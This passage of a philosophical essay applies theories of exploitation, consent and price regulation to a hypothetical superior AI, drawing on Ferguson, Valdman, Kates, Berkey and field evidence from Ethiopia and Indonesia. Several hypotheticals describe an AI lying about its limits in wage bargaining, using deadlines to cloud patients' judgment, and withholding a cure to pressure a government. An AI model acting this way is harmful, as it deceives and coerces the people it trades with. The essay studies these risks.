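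Muñoz explains this by distinguishing moral reasons from prerogatives. A prerogative permits you to do something without making it any better, and people usually have one to avoid large sacrifices. You have a prerogative to save nobody, because you would lose your arms by helping, but not to save one child instead of two, because you would lose your arms either way. Whether an act is permissible therefore depends on more than its place in a single ranking from worst to best. Similarly, an employer could have a right not to trade without having a right to trade on exploitative terms.

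Ferguson had defended the principle that Muñoz rejects. He argued that if a moral rule exists to promote something good, it is inconsistent for the rule to forbid an act that would produce more of that good. Faraci answers that this assumes all moral rules exist to promote good outcomes. Someone who thinks treating people fairly matters in itself need not accept that assumption.

I find no contradiction left once the principle goes, but the building does not explain why exploitation is wrong.

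Saving the second child takes no extra sacrifice from you, whereas raising the worker's wage from $3 to $51 would cost the firm $48 an hour. If people may refuse to make a sacrifice to help strangers, why can't the firm refuse this one? Muñoz admits that he can't fully answer this, and that an account of exploitation has to explain what is wrong with it beyond a failure to help.

The cost is a weaker excuse for a superior AI than for a small employer. Prerogatives to favor one's own interests make sense for people because they have only one body and one life, and moral demands would otherwise take up both. An AI that owned itself and earned $97 an hour from each of a million workers would have to show what keeping only $49 would prevent it from doing.

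### If you deal, deal fairly

Most critics of exploitation believe in a conditional duty to trade fairly, which means that nobody has to trade, but anyone who does must do so fairly. Kates gives the most developed argument for this duty, using two stories about a cake. In one, a man bakes a cake alone and offers his neighbour a slice. She cannot complain that the slice is small, because the cake is his. In the other, he has an oven and ingredients but cannot bake, so he asks her to do it. He was free to ask someone else, but once she has baked the cake, part of it is hers, and he has no more right than she does to decide how it is divided.

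Kates thinks employment resembles the second story, and that Zwolinski describes it as if it were the first. The firm and the worker in Hire produce a surplus of $98 together, and she has a claim to part of it before they discuss wages, so the firm is not giving her a present of $1 an hour. Kates holds that each side's share should match its contribution, but he doesn't say how to measure contributions. Poorer people who work elsewhere have no claim to this surplus, even if they need the money more, because they did not help to produce it.

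Buyers usually have no such claim either. Kates says this about people who pay inflated prices in an emergency, and it applies equally to the patient in Cure, who did nothing to produce the treatment. On his account, the AI does not exploit her, though it might wrong her in some other way. She would have a better case if the AI had found the cure by studying her medical records. Otherwise, unlike the worker, she cannot base her complaint on a contribution and has to appeal to a duty to rescue.

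That contribution depends on whether the firm can replace her. Kates points out that an employer cannot claim the whole surplus just because it would not exist without him, since it would not exist without the worker either. This is true while only people can do the job. If AI can do it for $5 an hour, the firm could earn most of the surplus without her, and she might be entitled only to a share of the remaining $3 rather than a share of the whole $98.

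In *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation*, Berkey raises a more general problem for conditional duties, which is that an employer can satisfy them by not hiring anyone. Suppose a fair wage were $5.10 an hour and AI could do the work for $5. By using AI, the firm would save ten cents an hour and the worker would lose $3.10, but the firm would still have met its duty. A firm that already employed people for $3 could also meet the duty by dismissing them all. One could add a duty not to dismiss workers, but Berkey notes that this would often stop an employer from replacing well-off staff with people who needed the jobs far more.

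This objection does not show that conditional duties are unreal. Someone who avoids promising to help you move house has no duty to turn up, even if you badly needed her. But conditional duties of fair trade protect people only while somebody wants to trade with them, so an AI could fulfil every such duty and still leave most people with nothing.

### The people left out

Berkey also thinks that most theories overlook some of the people whom exploiters wrong. Suppose ten patients need the drug and the man has only one dose. All ten beg to buy it for 90 percent of their future income. He sells it to one, and the other nine die. It would be strange if only the survivor had a complaint, since he had no special duty to her and treated her better than the rest. Berkey concludes that the man owed it to all ten to sell one of them the dose at a reasonable price, so he wrongs them all.

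Someone could reply that the man wrongs all ten people by making the offer but exploits only the one who accepts. Berkey answers that, from the start, the man owed it to everyone who needed the drug to provide it at a reasonable price, not just to make sure that somebody got it.

Jobs raise the same issue. If 10,000 people apply to the firm in Hire for 500 positions at $3 an hour, the 9,500 it rejects go on earning $2, and their presence helps the firm keep the wage low. Berkey thinks the firm wrongs them too, even if it had no duty to hire anyone, because its conditional duty begins when it decides to hire from the group. If $51 is the fair wage, the firm underpays its 500 workers by a total of $24,000 an hour. Kates would give this money to the workers, who earned it. If the firm instead shared it equally among all 10,000 applicants, each would get $2.40 an hour.

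Kates has the better case about wages, since the rejected applicants did not help to produce anything. But Berkey's argument draws attention to a patient in Cure who can raise only $20,000. She never becomes the AI's customer and dies without a treatment that costs $10 to provide. She has a stronger complaint than those who pay $200,000 and live, although a theory that covers only completed trades would leave her out. The AI could save her by charging each patient slightly less than the most that patient could raise. It would then take almost everything from all of them, but nobody with $10 would die.

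### Millions of trades

The nonworseness claim applies only to trades that harm nobody else, a condition that one trade can meet more easily than a million trades can. In the valley, a household gains $15 a day by buying the AI firm's service, but its purchase adds about 2.5 cents to the bill of each of the other 999 households. Together they lose about $25, more than the buyer gains.

A defender of the claim could say that ordinary price changes should not count as harm. Anyone who buys a house makes houses slightly more expensive for other people, and it would be absurd to condemn her for it. The rule is sensible for single purchases, but it allows a trade to count as harming nobody else even when it leaves other people worse off. A million such trades can therefore leave everyone worse off.

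People who see this coming may be unable to prevent it. Landström, in *The Nonworseness Claim and Oppressive Double Binds*, argues that someone who takes a sweatshop job helps to sustain the practice of paying so little, while someone who turns it down remains in the poverty that makes such jobs attractive, so the unjust system continues either way. Landström concludes that those who benefit from the injustice have a duty not to put its victims in this position. An employer that had no part in making a poor person poor could fairly reply that offering her a job only adds to her options, but the AI firm in the valley sells the service and also collects the higher rents.

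Some conclusions about single trades still hold when there are many trades. Each household still has good reason to buy the service. If the worker in Hire has a claim to part of what she produces, she keeps that claim even if the firm employs a million others. But the fact that each person did better by trading than by refusing does not show that the whole economy is acceptable. Ferguson similarly says that his work on single trades does not straightforwardly apply to theories like Roemer's, which consider how an entire economy distributes its benefits.

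A superior AI may also lack the right to refuse to trade. A farmer who refuses to sell to a customer does little harm if the customer can buy from another farm. But if one AI owned nearly all the farmland and refused to sell food to anyone, people would starve, and few people would think it had a right to do that. Without that right, it could not justify its prices by saying that they left people better off than if it had sold them no food.

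## Whether consent makes unfair terms acceptable

Besides comparing the trade with no trade, a defender of the firm in Hire could point out that the worker agreed to $3 an hour. People may give their work away, so perhaps they may also sell it for too little. Ferguson develops this defence in *Exploitation's grounding problem*. It mostly does not depend on the nonworseness claim, since the worker's agreement might make hiring her for $3 permissible even if it were morally worse than leaving her alone.

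### The power to accept a bad price

Ferguson grants that an unfair division is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against a trade but something else can outweigh or cancel it. Consent often cancels wrongs, as when it turns assault into a boxing match or theft into borrowing. But the consent must be valid, meaning that the person gives it in conditions good enough to change what the other party may do. Someone who hands over his car at gunpoint agrees in a sense, but his consent isn't valid. Ferguson argues that valid consent to an unfair price makes it permissible to charge that price, so an exploiter wrongs someone only if that person's consent was invalid.

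The argument would fail if people could not give up their right to a fair price, in the way that most people think nobody can sell herself into slavery. Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control, including the power to waive it, so a worker with a right to a fair wage can accept less. On the interest theory, rights protect people's interests, and some may do this better if nobody can waive them. Minimum-wage laws work this way. Ferguson replies that being turned away is worse for the worker's interests than a low wage. He thinks that if her interests don't give her a right to be hired, they can't give her an unwaivable right against an offer that leaves her better off.

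This reply leaves out how an unwaivable right would change the offers she gets. Suppose the fair wage in Hire is $51 an hour and her consent can't make it permissible to pay her less. A firm that wanted to act rightly would then pay her $51, since it would still gain $49 an hour. If she could waive the right, the firm could offer her $3 instead, which would cost her $48 an hour. Being able to waive it helps her only if the firm wouldn't hire her at the fair wage, for example because AI could do the work for $5. The interest theory therefore supports an unwaivable right to a fair wage only while firms need people.

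### Gifts and bad bargains

Ferguson also compares unfair trades with things that nearly everyone allows. Adults may buy cigarettes, lottery tickets and risky investments, although these tend to leave them worse off. If valid consent can excuse selling people things that harm them, it should also excuse an unfair trade that helps them. People may also work for nothing. Ferguson once had an old smartwatch that would have sold online for about $75, which he supposes was a fair price. He thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20, but his partner suggested that this was a little greedy, so he gave it to the neighbour for free. He was free to sell the watch for $75 or give it away, so it would be strange to say that the neighbour would have wronged him by paying $20.

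One objection is that a gift differs from a bad bargain. Someone who sells a watch for $20 as a favour, which the philosopher Hillel Steiner calls a "benefit", doesn't want more for it, but the worker in Hire would happily take more than $3. Ferguson replies that it is up to the seller whether to do someone a favour or to get the best price she can. He asks why she should be able to give up money for another person's sake but not accept a poor price for her own. He adds that the buyer often can't tell the difference. If the objection were right, two buyers could pay the same low price to equally willing sellers, and only one of them would do wrong, because his seller secretly wanted more.

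The point about buyers hardly applies to a superior AI, which would know that the worker wanted more. The comparisons also omit the worker's lack of a better option. Ferguson could have gotten $75 for his watch, and a smoker can keep her money and be healthier, but the worker's only alternative to $3 is $2. Ferguson would say that this bears on whether her consent is valid, not on what valid consent can do. He suspects that most readers will agree with him that the real dispute is about validity.

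### What makes consent invalid

Fraud is the easiest case. If a recruiter lures workers with false promises, and they would have refused had they known the truth, their agreement does not excuse what he does. Ferguson considers the unfair wage a secondary wrong, because the lie both produces it and prevents the workers' consent from excusing it.

Pressure can also make consent invalid, but high stakes alone do not. Ferguson imagines a new PhD with two job offers and a few weeks to choose between them. Her decision is stressful, but her consent is probably valid. If one department had demanded an instant answer, she might have made a mistake she regretted, and her consent might not have counted. Used-car salesmen rush people so that they won't notice a bad price. Poverty doesn't usually confuse people in this way. Ferguson points out that someone choosing between a sweatshop and subsistence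 farming is likely to know very well which is better for her.

A superior AI could be far better than any salesman at finding the deadline or tone of voice that would stop a particular patient from thinking clearly. In Cure, the AI would not need to cloud the patient's thinking, because she would still pay $200,000 after a month of calm reflection.

Ferguson thinks coercion is the most promising explanation of what is wrong in most familiar cases. He follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in defining coercion as getting someone to do something by credibly threatening to do something wrong. A boat owner who demands a fortune from a drowning swimmer is threatening to let her drown. Letting her drown would be wrong, so her agreement is invalid. A job offer could be coercive for the same reason. If it would be wrong to leave a woman picking rags for a living, an employer coerces her by telling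 her to accept his terms or go back to picking rags.

If coercion means threatening to do something impermissible, it is hard to show that sweatshop owners coerce their workers. Most people think an employer may choose not to hire someone, which would make the threat not to hire permissible even when the worker's other options are terrible. One could argue that employers have a duty to hire everyone they would otherwise underpay, but Ferguson finds this implausibly demanding. Such a duty would also make employers who hire nobody, such as a company that replaces its workers with machines, guiltier than sweatshop owners, because they actually do what sweatshop owners only threaten to do.

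An unfair price doesn't seem to make consent invalid by itself. Ferguson describes a tenured academic who takes a badly paid side job to fund her photography. She is well off, understands the offer, and perhaps just dislikes haggling, so her consent seems valid despite the low wage.

Consent may also be partly valid. Someone who gives up a bite of her sandwich because a man threatens to flick her ear has been coerced, but only slightly. Ferguson suggests that consent cancels unfairness once its validity passes some threshold, though he doesn't say where the threshold is. An AI might combine a short deadline, a slightly misleading phrase and a well-chosen moment. None of these would matter much alone, so the threshold would have to apply to their combined effect.

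### When people cannot reasonably refuse

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman puts much less weight on consent. *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) argues that people have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from anyone who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse their offers. Valdman does not think rules against harm and coercion, or a duty to rescue, can fully explain this duty. On his view, an employer who takes too much from a worker with no reasonable alternative wrongs her, even if she understood her contract perfectly and he threatened nothing he wasn't entitled to do.

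In *Exploitation and Consent*, Zwolinski (2018) also separates the two issues. He argues that defective consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, though it may affect how serious a case is. The philosopher Wilkinson, whose view the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) discusses, agrees that defective consent is not sufficient but thinks it is necessary, along with an unfair division. In one example, a government picks Paula at random to receive over €1 billion and doesn't let her reject the money. Nobody has exploited Paula, even though she has not consented.

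In practice, Ferguson and Valdman would often agree. Both would condemn a rescuer who demands a fortune from a drowning swimmer, and neither would condemn the photographer's employer, since the photographer could easily have turned the job down. They would disagree when someone cannot reasonably refuse an offer from a person who had no duty to help her, as is the case for many sweatshop workers.

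Malmqvist and Szigeti take their definition of exploitation from Valdman but object that he never says why the duty exists. Their explanation draws on the philosopher Niko Kolodny's idea that people have a claim not to be placed beneath others in a social hierarchy. An exploited worker enters a relationship on terms she would have rejected if she had not been vulnerable, so that vulnerability shapes her working life from then on. By accepting, she also shows other people that she cannot manage without the job, which can be humiliating. Malmqvist and Szigeti think this wrongs her even if she benefits and consents.

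Ferguson could ask why she can't waive this claim too. The best answer may be that she consents only because she is vulnerable, so her consent is part of what puts her in the inferior position. But this can't be the whole explanation, since a patient agrees to surgery only because she is ill, and her consent is still valid.

### Applying the two theories

In Ferguson's theory, whether the patient's consent in Cure is valid depends on whether the AI may refuse to treat her. If it has a duty to give life-saving help that costs it nothing, as Horton argues, then it may not threaten to withhold the treatment unless she pays $200,000, and her consent is invalid. An AI that can provide another dose for $10 would find it much harder than a sweatshop owner to deny that it had such a duty. If the treatment only removed a small scar, the AI would probably be allowed to refuse to sell it, and her consent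 would be valid even at an outrageous price.

Valdman's theory doesn't require a duty to rescue. The patient cannot reasonably refuse, so whether the AI exploits her depends on whether its gain of $199,990 is excessive. It is excessive by the competitive-market standard, but under equal division the AI could have charged her more. Ferguson also needs a standard of fairness, since invalid consent doesn't make a fair price unfair.

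The theories disagree more clearly about Hire. The firm could have bought computers instead, so its offer is probably not coercive. If the firm was also honest and gave the worker time to think, $3 an hour does not wrong her on Ferguson's view. He allows that poverty could damage someone's health so badly that an employer would have a duty to help. At $2 an hour the worker earns less than the $4 she needs to live on, but her government may have a stronger duty to help her than the firm does. On Valdman's view, the firm almost certainly exploits her, since she has no reasonable alternative and it takes $97 of the $98 surplus.

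| Case | Ferguson | Valdman |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer's side job | Valid consent, so no wrong | She could easily refuse, so no wrong |
| Cure at $200,000 | Wrong if the AI had a duty to treat her and the price is unfair | Wrong if the AI's gain is excessive |
| Hire at $3 | Probably no wrong, because the firm need not hire her | Wrong |
| Hire at $3, if AI can do the work for $5 | Probably no wrong | Probably no wrong, because the firm gains only $2 |
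| Hire at $3, if a basic income covers her needs | Valid consent, so no wrong | She could reasonably refuse, so probably no wrong |

The last row may seem too lenient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Will Kymlicka's point that a worker with a safety net could still be exploited if she took a job for spending money and her employer kept too much of what she produced. If he is right, Valdman's theory is too narrow. But a basic income would let her turn down $3 and wait for a better offer, which might protect her more than a right to complain about the wage.

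On Ferguson's theory, how much an AI owns could affect whether consent to its offers is valid. An AI that owned nearly all the farmland would probably have no right to refuse people food, so threatening to do so would be coercive. Many people's consent could therefore become invalid as an AI bought up its competitors, even if it never changed a price or a wage.

### Agreeing without knowing what the AI gains

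The worker in Hire might know her wage, hours and duties without knowing that her work earns the firm $100 an hour, or that the firm would pay her much more if it had to. Ferguson concludes that consent is valid when people accurately understand the terms, have room to deliberate, and do not agree because of an impermissible threat. The worker seems to meet these conditions. But Ferguson also says that a lack of "certain information" can make consent invalid, as when a patient agrees to a medical procedure without being told about the alternatives. He does not say whether the other side's profit is information of this kind.

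Ordinary shopping suggests that consent can be valid even when a buyer doesn't know what the seller paid for the goods or how far the seller would drop the price. Customers rarely know either, and if this ignorance made their consent invalid, hardly any purchase would be valid.

However, Ferguson treats consent as a way of giving up a claim to a fair share, and it is hard to give up a claim without knowing you have it. Suppose the worker thinks an hour of her work is worth $4 to the firm. Splitting the surplus equally would give her $3, so she believes the wage is fair. By accepting $3, she hasn't agreed to let the firm keep $97 of a $98 surplus. In the smartwatch example, by contrast, Ferguson knew what his watch was worth.

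People can knowingly risk getting a bad price. Someone who buys a lamp at a flea market knows that the seller may have paid almost nothing for it, and she could look at other stalls first. A person bargaining with a superior AI might have no idea how much it stood to gain and no way to find out. A reasonable compromise is to treat her consent to the price as invalid if she had no fair chance to learn the truth and would have got better terms by knowing it. For example, if a worker accepts $3 an hour from a firm that can't easily replace her and would pay $50 rather than lose her, her ignorance could cost her $47 an hour. If thousands of other people would take the job for $3, knowing the firm's profit wouldn't raise her pay.

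Bluffing is harder to excuse. If the AI tells her that $3 is the most the firm can pay, it is lying, and by Ferguson's test for fraud her consent is invalid if she would have held out for more without the lie. Human negotiators often lie about their limits, so the test either invalidates consent in a lot of ordinary haggling or needs an exception for it. An exception makes sense when both sides expect some bluffing and each can sometimes see through it, but a person would seldom see through a superior AI's bluffs.

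Even if the firm printed its profit on the contract, a worker with no better option would still sign. If the only problem with her consent was that she didn't know the profit, the same $3 wage would wrong her before the firm printed it but not afterwards. Valdman's theory avoids this odd result because knowing the profit does not make it easier for her to refuse.

If consent without this knowledge is valid, and Ferguson is right about what valid consent does, then an honest AI could take nearly all the surplus from millions of trades without wronging its trading partners. They could still complain if it withheld help it owed them. Other people could complain too, since Ferguson claims only that consent cancels unfairness between the two parties. He discusses Nozick's example of the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who grows rich because fans gladly pay to watch him play. Their consent may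 show that he does not wrong them by taking their money, but his fortune could still give him too much power over others. Similarly, a patient who buys Cure cannot consent on behalf of other people affected by what the AI does with her $200,000.

If such consent is invalid, a superior AI would wrong people whenever it took too much in a private bargain they did not understand. That would not mean courts should cancel these deals. Justice Everywhere's *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* explains that compensation usually restores a victim to her earlier position, but returning a sweatshop worker to her position before the job would harm her. The worker in Hire should instead keep the job and receive the missing wages, which would be $48 an hour if $51 is fair. The patient's consent to the treatment can also be valid even if her consent to the price is not, since otherwise the AI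 would have had no permission to treat her.

People might also use their own AIs to bargain for them. If the firm would pay $50 to keep the worker, a capable AI could tell her so. It could do much less for her if thousands of other people were willing to work for $3.

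## Sweatshops and price gouging: the evidence and the case for intervention

Suppose the AI firm in Hire does wrong the worker by paying her $3 an hour. A government would still have to decide whether to stop it, and stopping it might leave her with $2. Wertheimer treated these as separate questions. He called the seriousness of a wrong its moral weight, and the reasons it gives anyone, including outsiders, to act its moral force. A government can also have good reasons to limit a price that wrongs no buyer, for example to stop one seller from becoming too powerful.

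The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the case against intervention with someone who sells water to disaster victims for $12 a bottle. If the state may use force only to prevent harm or protect rights, and nobody has a right to his water, it seems irrational to let him keep all of it but forbid him to sell it at a price thirsty people would accept. One reply is that a buyer may know enough to refuse any trade that would leave her worse off but not know that a shop two streets away charges $2. Banning the $12 price would then send her to that shop. This reply doesn't apply to the patient in Cure, who has no other seller to go to.

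Barnes (2013), in *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, thinks the usual defence of sweatshops takes too narrow a view of responsibility. Even if closing a sweatshop would leave its workers worse off, there may still be a duty to change the conditions that made working there their best option. Which remedy would help them most is partly an empirical question.

### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

Defenders of sweatshops usually assume that workers gain from the jobs, because workers would otherwise turn them down. Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, tested this with a randomised trial at five Ethiopian firms: a water-bottling plant, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe factory, and a textile and garment factory. The firms had more suitable applicants than jobs and used a lottery to decide who got an offer. There were 947 applicants, most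 of them unemployed women in their early twenties. The lottery gave 304 a job offer, 285 a grant of about $300 with five days of business training, and 358 neither. The jobs typically paid $1 to $1.50 a day for a week of 45 to 50 hours.

After a year, the job offers had not measurably raised people's incomes. Factory hours were a little steadier than informal work, but the pay seemed to be almost a quarter lower. Nearly a third of the people offered jobs left within a month and 77 percent within the year, often before they had found anything else. Among people offered jobs, 7.3 percent reported great difficulty with simple activities such as walking a short distance, compared with 4 percent of the control group, who got neither an offer nor a grant. People given grants earned 33 percent more than the control group, and only 9 percent of them had an industrial job at the end of the year, compared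 with 20 percent of the control group.

The applicants were not necessarily making a mistake. Blattman and Dercon think the applicants understood at least some of the risks and used the factories as a safety net until something better came up. A job can be better than having no work now without being better than the work a person would have found a few months later. Still, the trial weakens the inference that a worker who accepts a job gains from it, particularly when the harms come later than the wages.

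After five years, most of these differences had disappeared. *Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) found no lasting effect of the job offers on income, employment or health, and people who had received grants no longer earned more than the others. Only about one in six people still worked in a factory, even among those who had won an offer.

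A newer trial found a larger gain at first. Abebe, Buehren and Goldstein (2025), in *Do Factory Jobs Improve Welfare?*, followed 687 women who wanted factory work in an industrial park outside Addis Ababa, and helped a randomly chosen group of them apply. Eight months later, the women who got help were more likely to have a job, and their incomes were nearly 30 percent higher. After four years the difference had largely disappeared, mainly because the other women had found work too.

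So factory work can leave people better off, worse off or much the same, depending on the firm and on what other work is available. The Ethiopian applicants who weren't offered jobs caught up because they could find other work. If AI did most of the work, people whom firms turned away might never catch up. The worker in Hire would then gain more from her job over the years than the Ethiopian workers did from theirs, and would find it harder to leave.

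### Pressure on factories in Indonesia

Indonesia in the 1990s provides evidence about what happens when outsiders try to improve workers' terms. The United States threatened to withdraw trade privileges over the treatment of Indonesian workers, and the Indonesian government responded by raising the minimum wage. Meanwhile, activists campaigned against the factories that supplied Nike, Reebok and Adidas.

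Harrison and Scorse (2005), in *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, used data on Indonesian factories from 1990 to 1996 to separate the effect of anti-sweatshop campaigns from that of the minimum wage. The minimum wage applied everywhere, but the campaigns concentrated on textile, clothing and shoe factories in particular districts. Among factories in these industries that exported or had foreign owners, real wages for unskilled workers rose 20 to 25 percent more in the targeted districts than elsewhere. Exporters in these industries paid about $200 a year less than other exporters in 1990, but only $19 less in 1996.

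The higher minimum wage and the anti-sweatshop campaigns affected jobs differently. *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (Harrison and Scorse, 2004) estimated that the higher minimum wage reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points. The campaigns made factories more likely to close, but the surviving factories hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. The final version of the research, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010), again found no significant effect of the campaigns on employment, though profits and investment fell and smaller plants were more likely to close.

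Profits fell and employment held steady, as one would expect if the targeted factories had been keeping a margin they could afford to give up. The minimum wage also covered factories with less to spare. But the share of manufacturing output that Indonesia exported rose from 17 to 32 percent in these years, so growing demand may have prevented job losses that the same campaigns would have caused in a slump. Workers who lost their jobs when a factory closed were also not always hired by another.

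A campaign like this needs customers who can buy from someone else. People who disapproved of Nike could buy other shoes, but patients have no alternative to Cure and would die if they boycotted it.

### Prices after a disaster

In 1986 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published a survey that included a version of the snow-shovel case, in which a hardware store raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. Of the 107 people who answered, 82 percent called this unfair. Someone could agree that the price rise is unfair and still think the law should allow it.

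Zwolinski defends price gouging on moral and economic grounds. His moral argument applies the nonworseness claim to people who bring generators to disaster victims and charge a lot for them. His economic argument is that high prices lead people to buy only what they need and encourage sellers to bring more.

Suppose a shop has ten generators that it normally sells for $500, and forty households want one after a storm. At $500, the first ten people in the queue get them, including a man who wants to keep his beer cold. At $1,500 he doesn't buy one, but neither does a diabetic who has $600 and needs to refrigerate her insulin. High prices direct goods to the people with the greatest need only if those people can pay. The argument that high prices attract more supply is stronger. If a trader from another city could deliver more generators at a cost of $900 each, he would come if the price were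 capped at $1,200 but not if it were capped at $500.

Price limits can also affect people outside the trade. Many American states limited prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the economists Rik Chakraborti and Gavin Roberts compared counties with and without such rules. They concluded that the limits had increased contact between shoppers, because people went out more often to look for goods that had run out. The states that limited prices may have differed from the others in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

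The worry about shortages hardly applies to Cure. The AI can produce another treatment for $10, so the treatment would not run out at a low price. A high price only excludes patients who can't pay, without saving the treatment for those who need it most. The only remaining economic argument for a high price is that it rewards research.

### When a limit leaves room for the trade

Wertheimer gave a strategic argument for limiting some prices. A lone rescuer who could charge any price would demand a fortune. If the law forbade that, he might well perform the rescue for a reasonable fee, since he would rather have that than nothing. But where many rescuers compete, they already charge little more than their costs, and a limit below those costs would make them stop. The motorist in the snow will pay up to 100 for a tow that costs the driver 50. A lone driver could charge him the full 100, so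 a limit of 60 saves the motorist 40. If two drivers compete, the price is already 50, so a limit of 60 changes nothing, and with a limit of 40 neither driver will tow him.

The AI in Cure is like the lone driver with an enormous margin. A fair price limit should probably be higher than the competitive price of $110, because some research fails. If only one in ten projects succeeded, the AI would spend $10 billion for each cure and would have to charge ten million patients $1,010 each to break even. A limit of $2,000 would still leave it a good profit and save each patient $198,000.

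However, the argument assumes that the seller will accept the lower price when the alternative is no sale. A superior AI might refuse to sell, hoping that the government would back down as patients died. Once it has paid for the research, it earns $1,990 per patient at a price of $2,000 and $199,990 at the old price. If it cared only about its average profit, it would gain by refusing whenever it saw more than about a 1 percent chance of the government backing down. A human rescuer could make the same gamble, but he would have to watch someone drown, and he probably wouldn't have ten million later customers to make the gamble profitable.

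In Hire, the effect of a limit depends on what AI labour costs. This table gives the worker's hourly income under different minimum wages, assuming the firm pays no more than it has to and she goes back to her $2 alternative if it doesn't hire her.

| Minimum wage | AI cannot do the job | AI can do it for $5 | AI can do it for $3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $4 | $4 | $4 | $2 |
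| $51 | $51 | $2 | $2 |

A minimum wage of $51 raises her income by $48 an hour while the firm needs people, but it costs her $1 an hour once AI can do the job for $5. To help her, a government would have to keep lowering the minimum as AI became cheaper, and a minimum below $3 would do nothing for her. A minimum wage also covers many different jobs, so even before AI competes with people, a minimum of $51 would end every job that earned an employer less than that. This may be how Indonesia's minimum wage cost some workers their jobs.

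The strategic argument therefore supports limiting the prices that people pay to a superior AI more strongly than it supports raising the wages the AI pays them. A price limit can reduce the profit margin of an AI that sells a unique product, but an AI employer that can replace people cheaply would lose little by letting them go instead of paying them more.

### Giving people better alternatives

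The philosopher Allen Wood distinguished interference, which stops people from making exploitative deals, from redistribution, which gives the weaker party enough that she no longer has to accept them. He warned that interference alone can leave a vulnerable person worse off than exploitation would, because it takes away the deal without solving the problem that made her need it.

The grants in Ethiopia were a small test of redistribution. They more than halved the share of people in industrial jobs, apparently because recipients preferred to run their own businesses once they had the money to start. This required no law against low wages, and nobody lost the option of factory work. But the gains had disappeared after five years, so a single payment may not protect people for long.

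The form of help matters for the worker in Hire. Suppose she receives tools that let her earn $20 an hour on her own. The firm must then offer her at least $20 to hire her, and if it replaces her with AI, she can still earn $20. An unconditional income of $20 an hour, by contrast, comes whether or not she takes the job, so a wage of $3 an hour is still $1 more than her alternative pays. The income strengthens her position only because she needs the extra dollar less and can more easily refuse the job.

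Cash becomes the better remedy when human work is worth very little. Suppose a firm earns $100 from an hour of work that AI can do for 20 cents, and a government wants the worker to have $51 an hour. If the government somehow forced the firm to hire her at that wage, the firm would keep $49. If it instead let the firm use AI, taxed it $49 and gave her the money, the firm would keep $50.80, and she would still have $51 because she could earn $2 elsewhere. The firm would be better off, her income would be the same, and she would not have to do a job that nobody needed her to do.

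Redistribution is less reliable in Cure. If the government gave each patient another $100,000, an AI that could tell what each would pay might raise its price by $100,000. Another seller would help patients more than extra money would. A public laboratory that offered an equally good treatment for $1,000 would bring the AI's price down to about $1,000, however much money the patients had.

In a discussion on Justice Everywhere, a reader asked Malmqvist whether a guaranteed income would be better than compensating people after they had been exploited. He agreed it could prevent a lot of exploitation, but said good social arrangements would not remove every vulnerability. A sudden illness, for example, could still leave someone vulnerable.

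### Compensating people afterwards

Undoing the trade would leave victims worse off, so Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Remedial Duties*, measure their loss against where they would have been after a trade in which neither side gained more than it was entitled to. If a hiker with a snakebite pays $10,000 for an antidote whose right price was $10, the seller owes him $9,990.

By the same reasoning, if the fair price of Cure is $110, the AI owes each patient $199,890. Paying this would return almost all of the $2 trillion it collected from ten million patients. Unlike a price limit, compensation comes too late for anyone who couldn't afford the treatment and died.

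Malmqvist and Szigeti think money is not enough to remedy exploitation, because exploitation also puts its victims in an inferior position. A full remedy would also include a sincere apology and a more equal relationship. For sweatshop workers, this could mean protecting their right to form a union.

A meaningful apology and an equal say are both harder to get from an AI. It could word an apology perfectly, but if it can't be blamed for anything, the apology would mean little unless it came from its owner. A union depends on its members' ability to stop work. In Hire, a strike costs the firm $97 for every hour a worker stays away if only people can do the job, but $2 if AI can take over for $5 an hour. Workers could keep an equal say only if they had some other source of power, such as votes or a share in the firm.

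### Owning a share

Wider ownership would let people keep some of the gains from AI even if nobody needed their work. If the households in the valley had owned the land and power station jointly and leased them to the AI firm, the higher rents would have come back to them, and each would have had at least $115 a day instead of $50. This remedy doesn't require anyone to calculate a fair price for the firm's service.

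However, people may not keep what they receive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

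A superior AI would be an even better-informed buyer than those insiders. It could offer each person slightly more than she thought her shares were worth when she most needed cash, and each sale would benefit both sides in the narrow sense. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but it would also stop someone from selling them to pay for an operation. A compromise would let people spend the dividends while a public fund held the shares.

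It is also unclear what people would own if the AI owned itself. They could own the chips, land and power stations it used, but their income would then depend on the AI continuing to need those things from them, and it might build its own.

### Agreeing on shares in advance

Another possibility is to divide the gains before anyone knows who will be in the stronger position. The main example in Forethought's proposal concerns the United States and China. Each currently has 10 units of resources and an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country's utility is the logarithm of its resources, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units:

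½ × ln(10,000) + ½ × ln(1) = ln(100)

If they agree beforehand to take 5,000 units each, both get fifty times as much as that. But they have to agree early, because once either country's chance of winning exceeds about 92 percent, it would rather gamble than accept half.

Forethought applies the idea to companies and other groups as well as states. People in general could try to make such an agreement with whoever expected to control superior AI. Suppose people had only a 1 percent chance of winning. With the same preferences, they would be better off with any guarantee above 1.1 units, and the stronger side would give up as much as 880 units for certainty. Both sides could therefore gain from an agreement even if they were very unequal, but it could leave people with 2 units or 800. If the stronger side cared only about its average winnings, as a self-owning AI might, it would give up no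 more than about 100 units.

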